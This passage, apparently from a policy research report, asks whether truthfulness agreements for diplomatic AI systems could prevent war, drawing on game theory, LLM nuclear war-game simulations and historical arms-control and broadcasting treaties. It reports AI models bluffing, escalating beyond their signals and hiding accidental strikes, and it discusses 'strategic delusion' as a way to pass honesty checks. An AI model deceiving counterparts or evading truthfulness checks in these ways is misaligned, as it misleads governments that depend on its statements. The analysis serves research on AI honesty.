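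Published models differ on whether secrecy is the danger. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) summarises two of them. In Debs and Monteiro (2014), war is possible only when the state building up its forces has private information about its capabilities, which suggests that truthful statements could prevent such wars altogether. In Bas and Coe (2016), a strong state receives imperfect intelligence about the progress of a rival's programme, and its estimate of how soon the rival will finish predicts a preventive attack better than the programme's existence does. If so, a truthful answer about timing could start a war or postpone one, depending on the date.

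A, the rising state, can also reduce the danger if it can give B enough today that B would no longer gain by attacking. In an experiment on shifts of power, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high costs of fighting almost eliminated these wars when the rising side's first offer was large enough.

A state can also make war less likely by limiting its own advantage. Quek's examples include cutting military spending, stopping a nuclear programme and lifting an embargo. The United States decided against an oil embargo on Japan in 1940 for fear of provoking it, then imposed a total one in August 1941. The embargo would have steadily weakened Japan, which gave it a reason to fight soon. Just before the Pacific War, American diplomats drafted a proposal to suspend the embargo. This kind of restraint reduced conflict in Quek's experiments.

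An embargo is visible, but a rival may not be able to see whether a weapons programme has stopped. A truthful AI system could confirm that it has, so truthful statements may help more with commitment problems than one would expect, given that they cannot guarantee that a state will keep its promises.

### Races for advanced AI

Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two mechanisms to a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Delaney thinks both mechanisms make war more likely, but that commitment problems matter more.

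Satellites can show how much military equipment a state has and roughly how large its data centres are, but they can't show which algorithms run there or what the resulting systems can do. A rival would therefore learn more from a truthful system about AI than about tanks. The larger problem is that a country's promises may become unenforceable once it wins the race to superintelligence. Delaney thinks that a country which builds superintelligence alone would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that other countries could no longer constrain it. Its rivals might therefore prefer to attack before it succeeds.

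Delaney thinks more common knowledge about AI capabilities would probably reduce the risk of war, but warns that a country might become more worried after learning what capabilities its adversary had. The essay prioritizes ways to ensure that promises are kept, such as a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own country disempower others.

Readers who replied to the essay questioned its main premise. One had come to believe that the chance of a decisive advantage was below 10 percent, mostly because superintelligence would have difficulty disabling a rival's nuclear forces. Another expected governments to see AI as a useful commercial product whose military uses grew slowly, and to feel less threatened by it than by missiles.

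In the example, this disagreement determines whether B attacks. Suppose A truthfully reports that it will have superintelligence next year. If B puts the chance of a decisive advantage at just over 50 percent, as Delaney does, waiting is worth slightly less than 25 and B attacks. If B puts it at 10 percent, waiting is worth 45 and B stays at peace. If nuclear weapons raised B's losses from war from 20 to 45, fighting would be worth only 5, and B would attack only if it was more than 90 percent sure of losing everything by waiting. Delaney's argument therefore works only if rivals are both very confident about what superintelligence would do and willing to risk an extremely destructive war.

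Emery and colleagues model another danger in the same race. Two firms or states compete to build a powerful technology, and each can improve its chance of winning by neglecting safety, which raises the risk of a disaster that harms both. Each starts with a randomly drawn level of capability. The model compares races in which each competitor knows only its own level with races in which both levels are public.

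Public knowledge leads competitors to compete less if it reveals a wide gap between them, but to cut more corners if it reveals that they are nearly level. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. In an earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues (2016), public information was more dangerous under many conditions, but that model assumed that the slightest lead guaranteed victory. Emery and colleagues find that this result holds only in highly decisive races. When luck plays a larger part, public information is often safer.

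The disaster in this model is an accident caused by poor safety work, so the results don't apply directly to war. They suggest, though, that by truthfully describing its AI systems, a state could make war less likely while making an accident more likely, particularly if the two sides turned out to be nearly level.

Better information may not change behaviour much once a project is under way. The United States prioritised developing the atomic bomb over safety partly because it was uncertain about Germany's progress. Yet Emery and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

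### Signals and actions in Payne's nuclear games

Payne's simulation is the most detailed evidence on how AI systems bluff in a crisis. Each of the three models played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Before choosing its signal and action, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

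The models' actions matched their signals about 70 percent of the time. The rate was 75 percent for GPT-5.2, 72 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 50 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation. But it went further than it had signaled in 70 percent of cases in the middle range, where the nuclear options begin, and in 60 percent at the highest levels. Its opponents failed to adapt, although the game showed them Claude's recent record.

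A state that judged Claude by its conduct in minor disputes would have trusted it too much in a serious one. Past honesty is therefore weak evidence that an AI system will comply with a truthfulness agreement, unless some of that honesty was in high-stakes situations.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models. Payne attributes this to its reliably signalling restraint and acting with restraint, which taught opponents that they could push it around. But Claude's actions matched its signals almost as often, and Claude won all six of its own open-ended games against other models. Honesty therefore can't account for the difference, and GPT-5.2's losses don't show that a state is worse off if its systems tell the truth. GPT-5.2 also made 241 conditional threats to Claude's 34 and often failed to carry them out. In its private notes, Claude described GPT-5.2 as a bluffer.

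The scoring rule is a more likely explanation. On each turn, the player that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and the game ended when one side had gained enough. A player that held back therefore tended to lose territory, whether or not it had honestly announced that it would hold back. And since no model ever conceded anything, a player could not get a better settlement by making an honest threat either.

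GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of them, it held back for 18 turns and then launched several tactical nuclear strikes. Payne says it exploited a reputation for restraint, but leaves open whether this was deliberate. Yet GPT-5.2 signaled exactly the action it chose on that turn. Its opponent couldn't use the warning because players saw each other's signals only after both had acted. A truthful message sent in time might have changed the outcome, but the simulation couldn't test this.

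Payne's claim that high mutual credibility accelerated conflict rests on the three games that models played against themselves:

| Pairing | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Payne argues that the two copies of Claude escalated instead of backing down when they believed each other's threats. Credibility can embolden a player or restrain it, depending on what the player is credibly committed to doing. This explanation is plausible, but it fits only one of the two high-credibility games. The other, between copies of GPT-5.2, ran to the limit without going beyond nuclear signalling. The Gemini pair had low credibility but made the earliest nuclear move of all.

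The scenarios also differed. In the Claude game, a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, which is close to a commitment problem. The GPT-5.2 game was about keeping the trust of allies. Two copies of Claude are also a poor stand-in for two truthful states, because Claude usually did more than it had signalled once a crisis turned nuclear. The result is only weak evidence against an agreement, but it is a reason to run more games.

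The simulation's accidents are more relevant. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning into something more aggressive than the model had chosen, and only that model knew it was unintended. Such accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Models were invited to consider telling their opponents, but none did, and the opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression.

Without an agreement, a state's claim that it attacked by accident would be hard to believe, because a state that had attacked on purpose could say the same. If AI systems could not make this claim falsely, a government that had made a real mistake could explain it credibly. This benefit does not depend on either side's resolve or strength, and it might be among the easier ones to obtain. Judging by a few of the models' private notes, some governments would still stay silent, because an accident can make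 a state look reckless, which can be useful.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in all the findings, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tested. Deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the rest of the scenario. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) adds that all the games were in English, which limits a study of diplomacy. No game included a rule against false signals.

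### Later simulations

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran a much simpler game 320 times with four models. In each period, players chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking while the other did nothing, but both did better if neither attacked than if both did. War broke out in 65 percent of the 80 basic games and in 42.5 percent of the 80 games in which players could send public messages. A player could promise peace in a message and attack anyway.

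The difference in wars between the two versions is weak evidence that talking prevents wars even when lying is allowed. Nearly all the wars in both versions began in the first period, and players could read each other's messages only in later ones, so most of the difference must have arisen before anyone had received a message. Perhaps being told about the channel made the models more cooperative. The players also had no secret strength or resolve to reveal, so the game has more to do with the temptation to strike first than with private information.

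The outcome of a simulated war can depend as much on the game's rules as on the models playing it. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game between pairs of models, 46 of 54 completed matches (85 percent) ended in a nuclear victory and one ended in peace. After the designers made conventional conquest easier, the nuclear share was 78 percent. Results like these can't be used to estimate how often real states would go to war.

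Truthful systems might also escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a dispute over Greenland and found that all of them escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion. The paper also made a qualitative observation that in one game Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, justified coercive moves with legal and institutional arguments instead of invented facts. A rule against falsehoods would not have stopped those moves.

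Researchers could test a truthfulness agreement directly, and fairly cheaply, with a game in which two players divide a prize or fight over it. Each player would keep secret how much it would lose in a war. The players would receive each other's messages before acting and could agree to any division of the prize. Researchers could run the same crises with and without a filter that blocked false messages, and compare the number of wars. They could also add crises in which one side secretly expected to become much stronger soon, to see how often the truth provoked an attack.

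## Learning from treaties that already required truthful statements

Governments have promised several times to limit how they deceive each other. The promises covered radio news, missile tests, nuclear material, and chemical and biological weapons, but never deception through AI systems. Some governments kept them and some did not, so the record is better evidence of how real states treat such a rule than any simulation.

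### The broadcasting convention of 1936

In the 1930s Germany and the Soviet Union used radio to send aggressive propaganda into other countries, whose governments could do little to stop it. In response, states at a conference in Geneva signed the *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (League of Nations, 1937) on 23 September 1936. Article 3 required states to stop any broadcast from their territory that was likely to harm international understanding through statements "the incorrectness of which is or ought to be known" to those responsible, and to correct harmful errors that came to light later. Article 4 required broadcasters to verify information about international relations by all means in their power, especially in a crisis.

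This standard is close to the one Evans and colleagues propose for AI, because "ought to be known" covers carelessness as well as lying. It was also narrow. Viscount Cranborne, who signed for Britain, told Parliament that Articles 3 and 4 did not affect the right to make propaganda and only "prohibit falsehoods on questions of fact" (Hansard, 1937).

Most of the governments that worried the treaty's supporters stayed out. Italy's delegation took a prominent part in the discussions but left the conference the day before the signing, according to *Influence of Radio* (Poverty Bay Herald, 1936). Germany and Japan never signed. The Soviet Union signed but did not ratify, and declared in a statement published by the League of Nations that the treaty created no formal obligations between states without diplomatic relations. The United States cooperated but declined to join because its constitution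 gives such weight to free speech, according to *Fake News and International Law* (Baade, 2018). The treaty had 28 signatories by March 1938, the British prime minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1938), and Baade counts 22 states that went on to join. Critics at the time objected that these states would not have made such broadcasts anyway.

Compliance would have been fairly easy to check, because anyone with a receiver could record a broadcast. Under Article 7, either side could ultimately take an unresolved dispute to arbitration or a court. But Baade finds that no state ever applied the convention, and it played no significant part before or during the Second World War. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a rule against falsehoods can restrain a government that has accepted it.

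In 1982 the Soviet Union ratified the convention while it was jamming Western radio stations and accusing them of subversion. Baade interprets this as an attempt to strengthen the Soviet legal position against those stations. East Germany followed and, according to its internal paper on joining, saw no need to change any of its laws. The Soviet government refused to let disputes go to a court or arbitrator unless every party agreed in each case, and reserved the right to take "any measures" to protect its interests. Britain objected to the first of these conditions and warned that the second might be incompatible with the treaty's purpose.

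Western members then left. According to the United Nations list of parties, the Netherlands gave notice of withdrawal in October 1982, France in April 1984, Australia in May 1985 and Britain in July 1985. Baade treats the last three withdrawals as reactions to the Soviet ratification. The timing of the Dutch notice is consistent with the same motive, since it came less than three weeks after the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Moscow had approved ratification (Hansard 1982). France, however, said it was leaving because its new broadcasting law appeared incompatible with the convention. Two months before Britain gave notice, a minister was still complaining about Soviet jamming of the BBC (Hansard 1985).

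A truthfulness agreement between two rivals would at least include the states that matter. It could still fail the way an earlier rule did in the 1980s, when one side saw that rule as a way to attack the other's statements and would not let anyone judge its own. Each party would therefore need to accept the procedure for settling disputes as a condition of joining.

The narrow wording also left room for deception. In January 2016, a 13-year-old girl from a Russian-German family went missing in Berlin for about 30 hours. Russian media reported her relatives' claims that foreigners had abducted and raped her and that the police refused to investigate. Phone data later showed that she had been at a friend's home, but by then hundreds of people had demonstrated outside the German chancellery. Baade concludes that the coverage by two Russian state-funded outlets would not have broken Article 3,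 because what they reported was strictly true. A diplomatic AI system could deceive in the same way by accurately quoting a general who is lying.

Other lawyers think Article 3 also covers distorted news. Baade prefers the narrow reading. All news selects some facts and omits others, so a government could use a ban on distortion against almost any report it disliked.

### The right of correction

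After the war, diplomats at the United Nations tried to avoid the question of who decides what is true. In the preamble to the *Convention on the International Right of Correction*, the parties accepted that an international procedure for verifying reports and punishing false ones was "not at present practicable". A state that considered a foreign news report false or distorted could instead submit its own version of the facts to any member country where the report had appeared.

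The receiving government had five days to release this correction to news organisations on its territory, "whatever be its opinion concerning the facts". If it failed, the complaining state could turn to the UN secretary-general, who had to publicise the correction within ten days. Corrections had to be free of opinion and no longer than necessary. Compliance was easy to judge because it depended only on whether the government had released the text in time.

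Few governments wanted the right. The convention opened for signature in 1953 and needed only six parties to take effect, but it didn't have them until 1962. Baade counts 17 parties in 2018, and no state had ever used the procedure. France, which ratified in November 1962 according to the United Nations, is the only permanent member of the Security Council that is a party.

Free speech explains the absence of the other major powers less well here, because no private publisher had to print anything. They probably had little to gain, since they could already spread their denials through their embassies and news agencies, and joining would have obliged them to circulate their rivals' denials too. In 1987 the Soviet agency Novosti reported that the United States had developed an "ethnic weapon" that would kill only Africans. Baade thinks it would have been sensible to use the right of correction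 in this case, but neither country was a party to the treaty.

States could add a similar procedure to a truthfulness agreement. A government that believed the other side's system had made a false statement would send a correction, and the other government would have to put it on record within a few days. This would take few resources and no court. However, it would do little for a state in a crisis, which can already get its rival's attention but needs the rival to believe it.

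### Satellites and missile telemetry

The American-Soviet arms agreements of 1972, known as SALT I, restricted concealment, a different kind of deception. Each side counted the other's missile launchers with its own satellites and other sensors. Article V of the Interim Agreement on offensive weapons, as reproduced by the National Academies, barred both sides from interfering with this monitoring or using "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded it. Neither side had to change its existing construction practices, so a state could keep using an assembly hall that was already covered.

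A truthfulness agreement would let states withhold information but not lie. SALT I did almost the reverse by restricting the concealment of launchers, so that each government could see the other's launchers and did not have to believe what the other said about them.

Negotiators took this further in SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979. The United States never ratified it, but both governments said they would observe its limits. Some of the facts that mattered most were invisible from space, such as how many warheads sat on a particular missile. The negotiators therefore replaced many of them with facts that the other side could observe. These examples come from the treaty text published by NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative:

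| What a rival wanted to know | What SALT II used instead |
|---|---|
| How many warheads a missile could release | The releasing manoeuvres in its flight tests, even if nothing came off |
| How many long-range cruise missiles a bomber carried | The most that any bomber of its type could carry on one mission |
| Whether a bomber could still perform a limited mission | Visible differences connected with that mission |
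| When a newly built bomber began to count | When it left the building where workers assembled it |

The negotiators also defined vague terms with numbers. For instance, the parties promised no "significant increase" in test launchers and agreed that an increase of 15 percent or more would count as significant.

They were less careful with telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits by radio during a test flight. A rival that intercepts these signals can estimate the missile's size and what it carries. SALT II allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry except where this impeded verification. Only the side trying to listen could know whether encrypting a particular signal impeded verification. Soviet negotiators asked which data the Americans needed, but the Americans would not say because the answer would have revealed what they could intercept.

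In January 1984 Ronald Reagan told Congress that Soviet encryption violated SALT II (Reagan Library, 1984). According to a press account in CIA files, a later American report said that encryption had affected tests of three new missiles and that no other normally available source could supply the missing data. In the START treaty of 1991, the two countries replaced SALT II's conditional rule with a ban on almost all encryption of telemetry. The treaty also required each side to hand over recordings of its flight tests, so neither had to explain why it needed a particular signal.

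The Soviet Union complied better with the clearer rules. Reagan's next report (Reagan Library, 1985) found it in compliance with SALT I provisions on reusing dismantled missile sites and converting old submarines. These findings are fairly good evidence, since the administration was accusing Moscow of many other violations and had little reason to be generous. But clear rules are easy to work around. The U.S. Government judged that one missile submarine rebuilt to carry modern cruise missiles broke no commitment, even though it was about as threatening as before.

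A clear rule did not always prevent cheating either. The same report accused the Soviet Union of building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the treaty on missile defences. Soviet officials said for about six years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but the United States did not have to rely on their word. American satellites had photographed the building, whose location and orientation were hard to reconcile with that explanation. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the government agreed to dismantle the radar.

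The United States and the Soviet Union discussed suspected violations in a private body, the Standing Consultative Commission. According to Everard's *Arms Control Discourse*, the commission was particularly active under Jimmy Carter, but Reagan's first administration heavily downplayed it, and public allegations of cheating made useful dialogue harder. Everard also quotes the analyst Amrom Katz's joke, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." It applies to every case here, because historians can count only the violations that someone discovered. The record therefore probably makes all these treaties look more successful than they were.

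### Declarations that inspectors can test

Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties go further and oblige governments to make statements. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, under which they must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Article III of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gives a new member 30 days to declare its weapons and the plants that made them. A government that wants to hide something can't decline to answer, as it could under most versions of a truthfulness agreement.

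Inspectors then compare the declaration with physical evidence. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples from its facilities and used the plutonium's decay to date its separation. One form of plutonium decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes any americium already formed, so whatever inspectors find must have built up since. About 5 percent of that plutonium decays within one year and about 9 percent within two, so inspectors can distinguish plutonium separated in different years.

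The samples indicated several operations between 1989 and 1991. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision, then left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had exposed a false statement within a year, but that alone did not stop the weapons programme.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared. Much of its weapons work went on at undeclared sites, so sampling at the declared ones could not reveal it. The International Atomic Energy Agency afterwards sought wider powers, because a declaration can be accurate but incomplete.

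Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have had both successes and failures. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents, under international supervision. But Libya's 2004 declaration omitted some mustard gas munitions, which became known only after Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes. Inspectors later found traces of agents it had not declared, and it repeatedly amended its declaration. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but none has ever done so. Governments may be reluctant to use strong inspection powers even after agreeing to them.

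### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined the treaty, helped to administer it as one of three depositaries, and secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme.

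In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory, and Reagan's reports of 1984 and 1985 accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. But the American government could not prove this, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

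The accusation was right, but outsiders had reasons to doubt it. The same reports also accused Moscow of violating the ban on using chemical weapons, partly because of "yellow rain", a supposed toxin weapon in Southeast Asia. Many scientists came to believe that the yellow spots attributed to it were bee droppings. Without inspections, other governments had trouble telling which accusation was sound.

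In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information about their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union took part but did not reveal its biological weapons programme. Because nobody could check what it submitted, the exchange gave it another opportunity to mislead. The programme came into the open after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, 13 years after the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

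It is hard to say whether a truthful AI system would have exposed the programme sooner. Secrecy inside the Soviet government was tight, so a system with only the foreign ministry's records could have repeated the story about meat without lying, as some diplomats may have done. A system that could read the military's records would have had to admit the programme or decline to answer. Declining would have looked very suspicious, because the government had promised to have no such weapons.

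### Why counting missiles is easier than judging intentions

The record gives qualified support to the idea that narrow rules about checkable facts work better. They helped most with detection. The Krasnoyarsk radar and North Korea's plutonium were both physical things, and the lies about them were exposed fairly quickly. But a checkable fact isn't enough unless somebody is able to check it. The Soviet programme's anthrax cultures and fermenters were physical things too, and the programme survived because nobody had a right to inspect them.

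The comparison between treaties is also uneven. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the SALT limits and had satellites to monitor them, whereas the broadcasting convention did not bind the governments most likely to broadcast falsehoods in the 1930s. SALT might have worked better than the convention even with looser wording.

Comparing different articles of the same treaty avoids some of this problem. Under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors account for nuclear material by weight. Every member also promises in Article VI to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament "in good faith". The nuclear powers have said for decades that they are doing so, and many other members don't believe them. Inspectors can't settle this dispute because it is about what those governments intend.

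The biological convention has a related difficulty, because Article I bans agents such as anthrax only in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. Two laboratories may hold the same culture, one to make vaccines and the other to make weapons. Inspectors could look for supporting evidence, such as equipment for filling bombs, but they would still have to infer the purpose.

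Claims of resolve are harder still, because even later events may not show whether they were true. Suppose a state's AI system says that there is an 80 percent chance that its government will fight if a rival rejects its terms. The rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that this is a bluff, in which case the real figure is 40 percent. The rival rejects the terms, and the state backs down. An honest state would do that 20 percent of the time and a bluffing one 60 percent of the time, so the chance that it was bluffing rises to:

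(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25 percent

The statement was still probably true. The rival would need to see several such crises to be confident of a lie, and most pairs of states don't have that many. A single good plutonium sample can be more informative.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI lacks the kind of physical measurement that arms control depends on. Their example is two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked the same from outside, although the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. Experts developed a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted, without relying on anyone's account of which missile was inside.

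Negotiators could borrow SALT II's solution and require truthful answers about facts that leave records, instead of about resolve. A government's AI system might have to say truthfully whether reservists had received orders or whether the cabinet had authorised an attack. A rival could check some of these answers against satellite images or later disclosures, though checking them promptly might expose military secrets. But a government can issue such orders as part of a bluff, and one that is fully prepared to fight may not have issued them yet. The answers that are easiest to check would therefore only partly reveal whether the government would really go to war, which is what a rival most needs to know.

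## Writing the rule: which systems, which statements and what standard of truth

In October 1962 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told John F. Kennedy that Soviet aid to Cuba served only to defend the island, although he knew that it included nuclear missiles. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, also told American officials that month that Cuba had no offensive weapons, but he believed it because Moscow had kept the missiles secret from him. Anyone drafting a truthfulness agreement has to decide whether an AI system would break it by making a false statement because its own government had misled it, as Dobrynin did. The drafter must also choose which systems and statements to cover, and who will judge disputed statements.

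### Three possible standards

Gromyko's statement would violate an honesty rule, but Dobrynin's would not. That may be fair to the two men, but the Soviet government benefited from both denials.

Governments have far more control over the beliefs of an AI system than over those of an ambassador. For example, they can choose which records the system reads. Evans and colleagues add that training can produce false beliefs that nobody planned. If a system is rewarded both for passing honesty checks and for making a useful false claim, it can get both rewards by coming to believe the claim. They call this strategic delusion. If developers learn to change a system's beliefs temporarily, a foreign ministry could make its plans with an accurate copy and negotiate with a deluded one. It could also build a system so hard to interpret that nobody could establish what it believed.

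Honesty tests are still useful as a supplement. If a system is usually truthful and also asserts only what it believes, its rare errors are less likely to be lies chosen for their effect.

A truthfulness rule would treat both denials as breaches, but someone would have to establish the facts. The Americans had aerial photographs of the missiles when Gromyko spoke to Kennedy, but Kennedy didn't mention them because he had not settled on a response. Even a government that can prove a lie may not want to do so at once. A government without such evidence might be unable to prove the lie until the archives open.

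Evans and colleagues propose a two-step test for negligent falsehoods. Evaluators first ask whether a statement was unacceptably likely to be false, using everything learned since. They then ask whether an AI system could feasibly have recognised this, given the information within its reach and the abilities of AI at the time. The system's reason for making the statement doesn't matter. Evaluators accept less doubt when a statement sounded more confident, so a claim that is 60 percent likely to be true may fail if the system presented it as certain.

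To decide what was feasible, evaluators could use a benchmark, a group of AI systems that score statements for accuracy from 0 to 1. A statement counts as negligent only if the evaluators and the benchmark both score it below a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and a diplomatic system says that a base holds 40 missiles when it holds 60. Evaluators who have counted the missiles give the statement 0.02. The benchmark systems give it 0.7, because they have the same records as the diplomatic system and those records show 40. The statement therefore does not count as negligent. If the benchmark systems could also read the defence ministry's inventory, they might give it 0.05, and it would count as negligent. The rule therefore has to specify which records the benchmark systems can use.

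Evans and colleagues also consider comparing a statement with what other systems that do similar work would say. That would be less useful in diplomacy, where there are few such systems and all of them have reasons to exaggerate. Under either method, less capable systems should be held to the same standard as others, because a lower standard would give governments a reason to use them as negotiators.

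Vague words need a rule too. Soviet officials could argue that the missiles in Cuba were defensive because their purpose was to protect the island. Evans and colleagues would weight each reading of a statement by how likely a listener is to adopt it. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the listener takes "defensive" to exclude missiles that can reach American cities, a reading that scores 0. The other reading, about purpose, might score 0.8. The statement as a whole then scores:

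0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

It would fail at any plausible threshold. Drafters can spare the judges some of this work by defining the important terms in advance, as the negotiators of SALT II did.

### A missile count, a threat and a promise

The three standards can give different verdicts on the same statement.

| Statement | Honesty | Truthfulness | Avoiding negligent falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
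| "The base holds 40 missiles" (it holds 60) | Passes if the system believes it | Fails | Fails if the records that count showed 60 |
| "We will fight over this island" | Passes if the system believes it | Unclear unless the rival takes the island | Fails if the records that count made a fight unlikely |
| "We will withdraw by 1 June if you do" | Passes if the system expects a withdrawal | Depends on what happens by 1 June | Fails if the state breaks its word without a good excuse |

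The missile count is the easiest to judge. If a base commander had lost track of the stock and the whole government believed there were 40 missiles, the statement that there were 40 would be false but not negligent.

The threat is about what leaders will do, and they may not have decided yet. If the rival stays away from the island, nobody learns whether they would have carried it out. The negligence standard has an advantage here, because adjudicators can examine what the government knew when its system made the threat. Cabinet minutes showing that ministers had ruled out a war would be enough to prove a violation. But few governments would hand over such minutes, and a leader who has privately decided not to fight may not have told the cabinet.

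A drafter could require systems to attach a probability to any threat. American intelligence analysts use a fixed scale, on which "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. If an annex set out a similar scale, both sides would know how strong a warning was meant to be. The scale would not make a bluff much easier to prove, except in extreme cases.

If the negligence standard treated broken promises between states as falsehoods, the truthfulness agreement would also guarantee every other bargain the systems negotiated, and each dispute over performance would become an accusation of lying. It seems better to leave promises out and cover the facts around them. For example, a system could truthfully report that the cabinet had approved a promised withdrawal and, later, that the last unit had left. Evans and colleagues suggest using such later confirmation to expose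 broken commitments.

### Checks before and after a system speaks

Certification takes place before a state starts using a system, and adjudication takes place after someone has challenged a particular statement. Certifiers need thorough access to the system, tests that can detect lying, and proof that the state uses the system it submitted. Adjudicators need recordings of the system's statements and their context, evidence about the facts, and some way to punish a breach.

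States would dislike both certification and adjudication. Certification means opening a negotiating system to people who may work for the rival, and adjudication means opening files on the subject of the dispute. Certification might catch a system built to lie before a crisis begins, whereas a ruling six months into a war can only deter later lies. Evans and colleagues suggest a cheap first check on most challenged statements and a full investigation of the few that remain doubtful. In a crisis, the first check could be an exchange of corrections within hours, similar to the unused procedure in the 1953 convention but much faster.

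Neither process does much about true statements that mislead. Suppose a system says that its government has moved no missiles to the border this month, and omits that it moved them last month. Evans and colleagues propose asking follow-up questions, a method they call truthfulness amplification. The other side might ask, "Would an independent auditor judge that you misled me in the last three minutes?" If the auditor has a public record of past judgements, this question has a clear answer, and a false "no" would itself be a negligent falsehood. Questions about the system's motives, such as whether it chose its words to persuade, are harder to judge without tools for inspecting how it works.

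Two rival states would have no such auditor at first. They could set one up and have it rule on invented conversations before any real dispute arose, so that both sides' systems could learn what it considers misleading.

Follow-up questions also work only if the system answers them. Evans and colleagues hope that refusing to answer would look suspicious enough to discourage refusals, but diplomats refuse to answer all the time. A possible compromise would let a system refuse to discuss any subject, but require it to say on request whether a statement it has already made is misleading. A system bound by this rule would have little reason to give the clever answer about this month's missiles and would decline to discuss them instead.

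### Which systems to cover

The obvious systems to cover are AI agents that negotiate directly with the other state's officials or AI systems. Evans and colleagues mostly discuss conversations between AI and people, but they expect equally high standards to be useful when AI systems talk to each other.

AI systems that advise their own government are harder to cover. The government already wants the truth from them, but they may also draft a false message for an official to sign. To enforce a ban on such drafts, a rival would have to watch the government's private deliberations, which no government would agree to. An agreement could leave these advisers out unless their words reach the other side as the words of an AI system.

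Propaganda systems address the rival's public, often under false names. If the agreement included them, states would again argue, as they did over the 1936 broadcasting convention, about which news is false and which is merely slanted. Leaving them out would let a government spread a bluff through thousands of automated accounts. A published list of covered systems would limit the damage, because the rival's officials would know that the agreement did not cover statements from any other system, but it would not help ordinary people who believed the propaganda.

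### Sending a person instead

A government can get around any rule that covers only AI by having a minister tell the lie. Evans and colleagues deliberately leave human speech unregulated, partly because a system for enforcing truthfulness would do far more harm if it were captured and also covered people.

The rival can then ask the government's AI system to confirm what the minister said. If the system declines, the rival has some reason to doubt the minister. But the minister can reply that the president made the decision an hour ago and nobody has updated the system yet. The agreement might allow one day for updates, after which the rival could ask again. That would expose some bluffs in a dispute lasting weeks, but it would rarely help in a crisis that is over within hours.

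Conversely, a lying AI system might pass itself off as a human official. Evans and colleagues point out that nobody has to expose it as an AI, as long as it can't pretend to be a certified system. The rival state would trust its messages no more than any other uncertified claim.

### Briefing the system with falsehoods

In April 1961 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, displayed a photograph of a bomber that a Cuban defector had supposedly flown to Florida. The CIA had invented the defector as cover for its own air raid on Cuba, but Stevenson did not know this. Evans and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false. They think it reasonable to say that the company has lied.

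The proposed remedy is to trace the source of the bad information. If a system had good reason to rely on an outside source that turned out to be wrong, nobody is at fault. If its principal misled it, or failed to give it information it should have had, the principal is responsible as though the system had knowingly made a false statement. For a truthfulness agreement, this means judging a system's statements against what its government knew. In the example of the 40 missiles, the benchmark systems would get the defence ministry's inventory, and the statement would fail.

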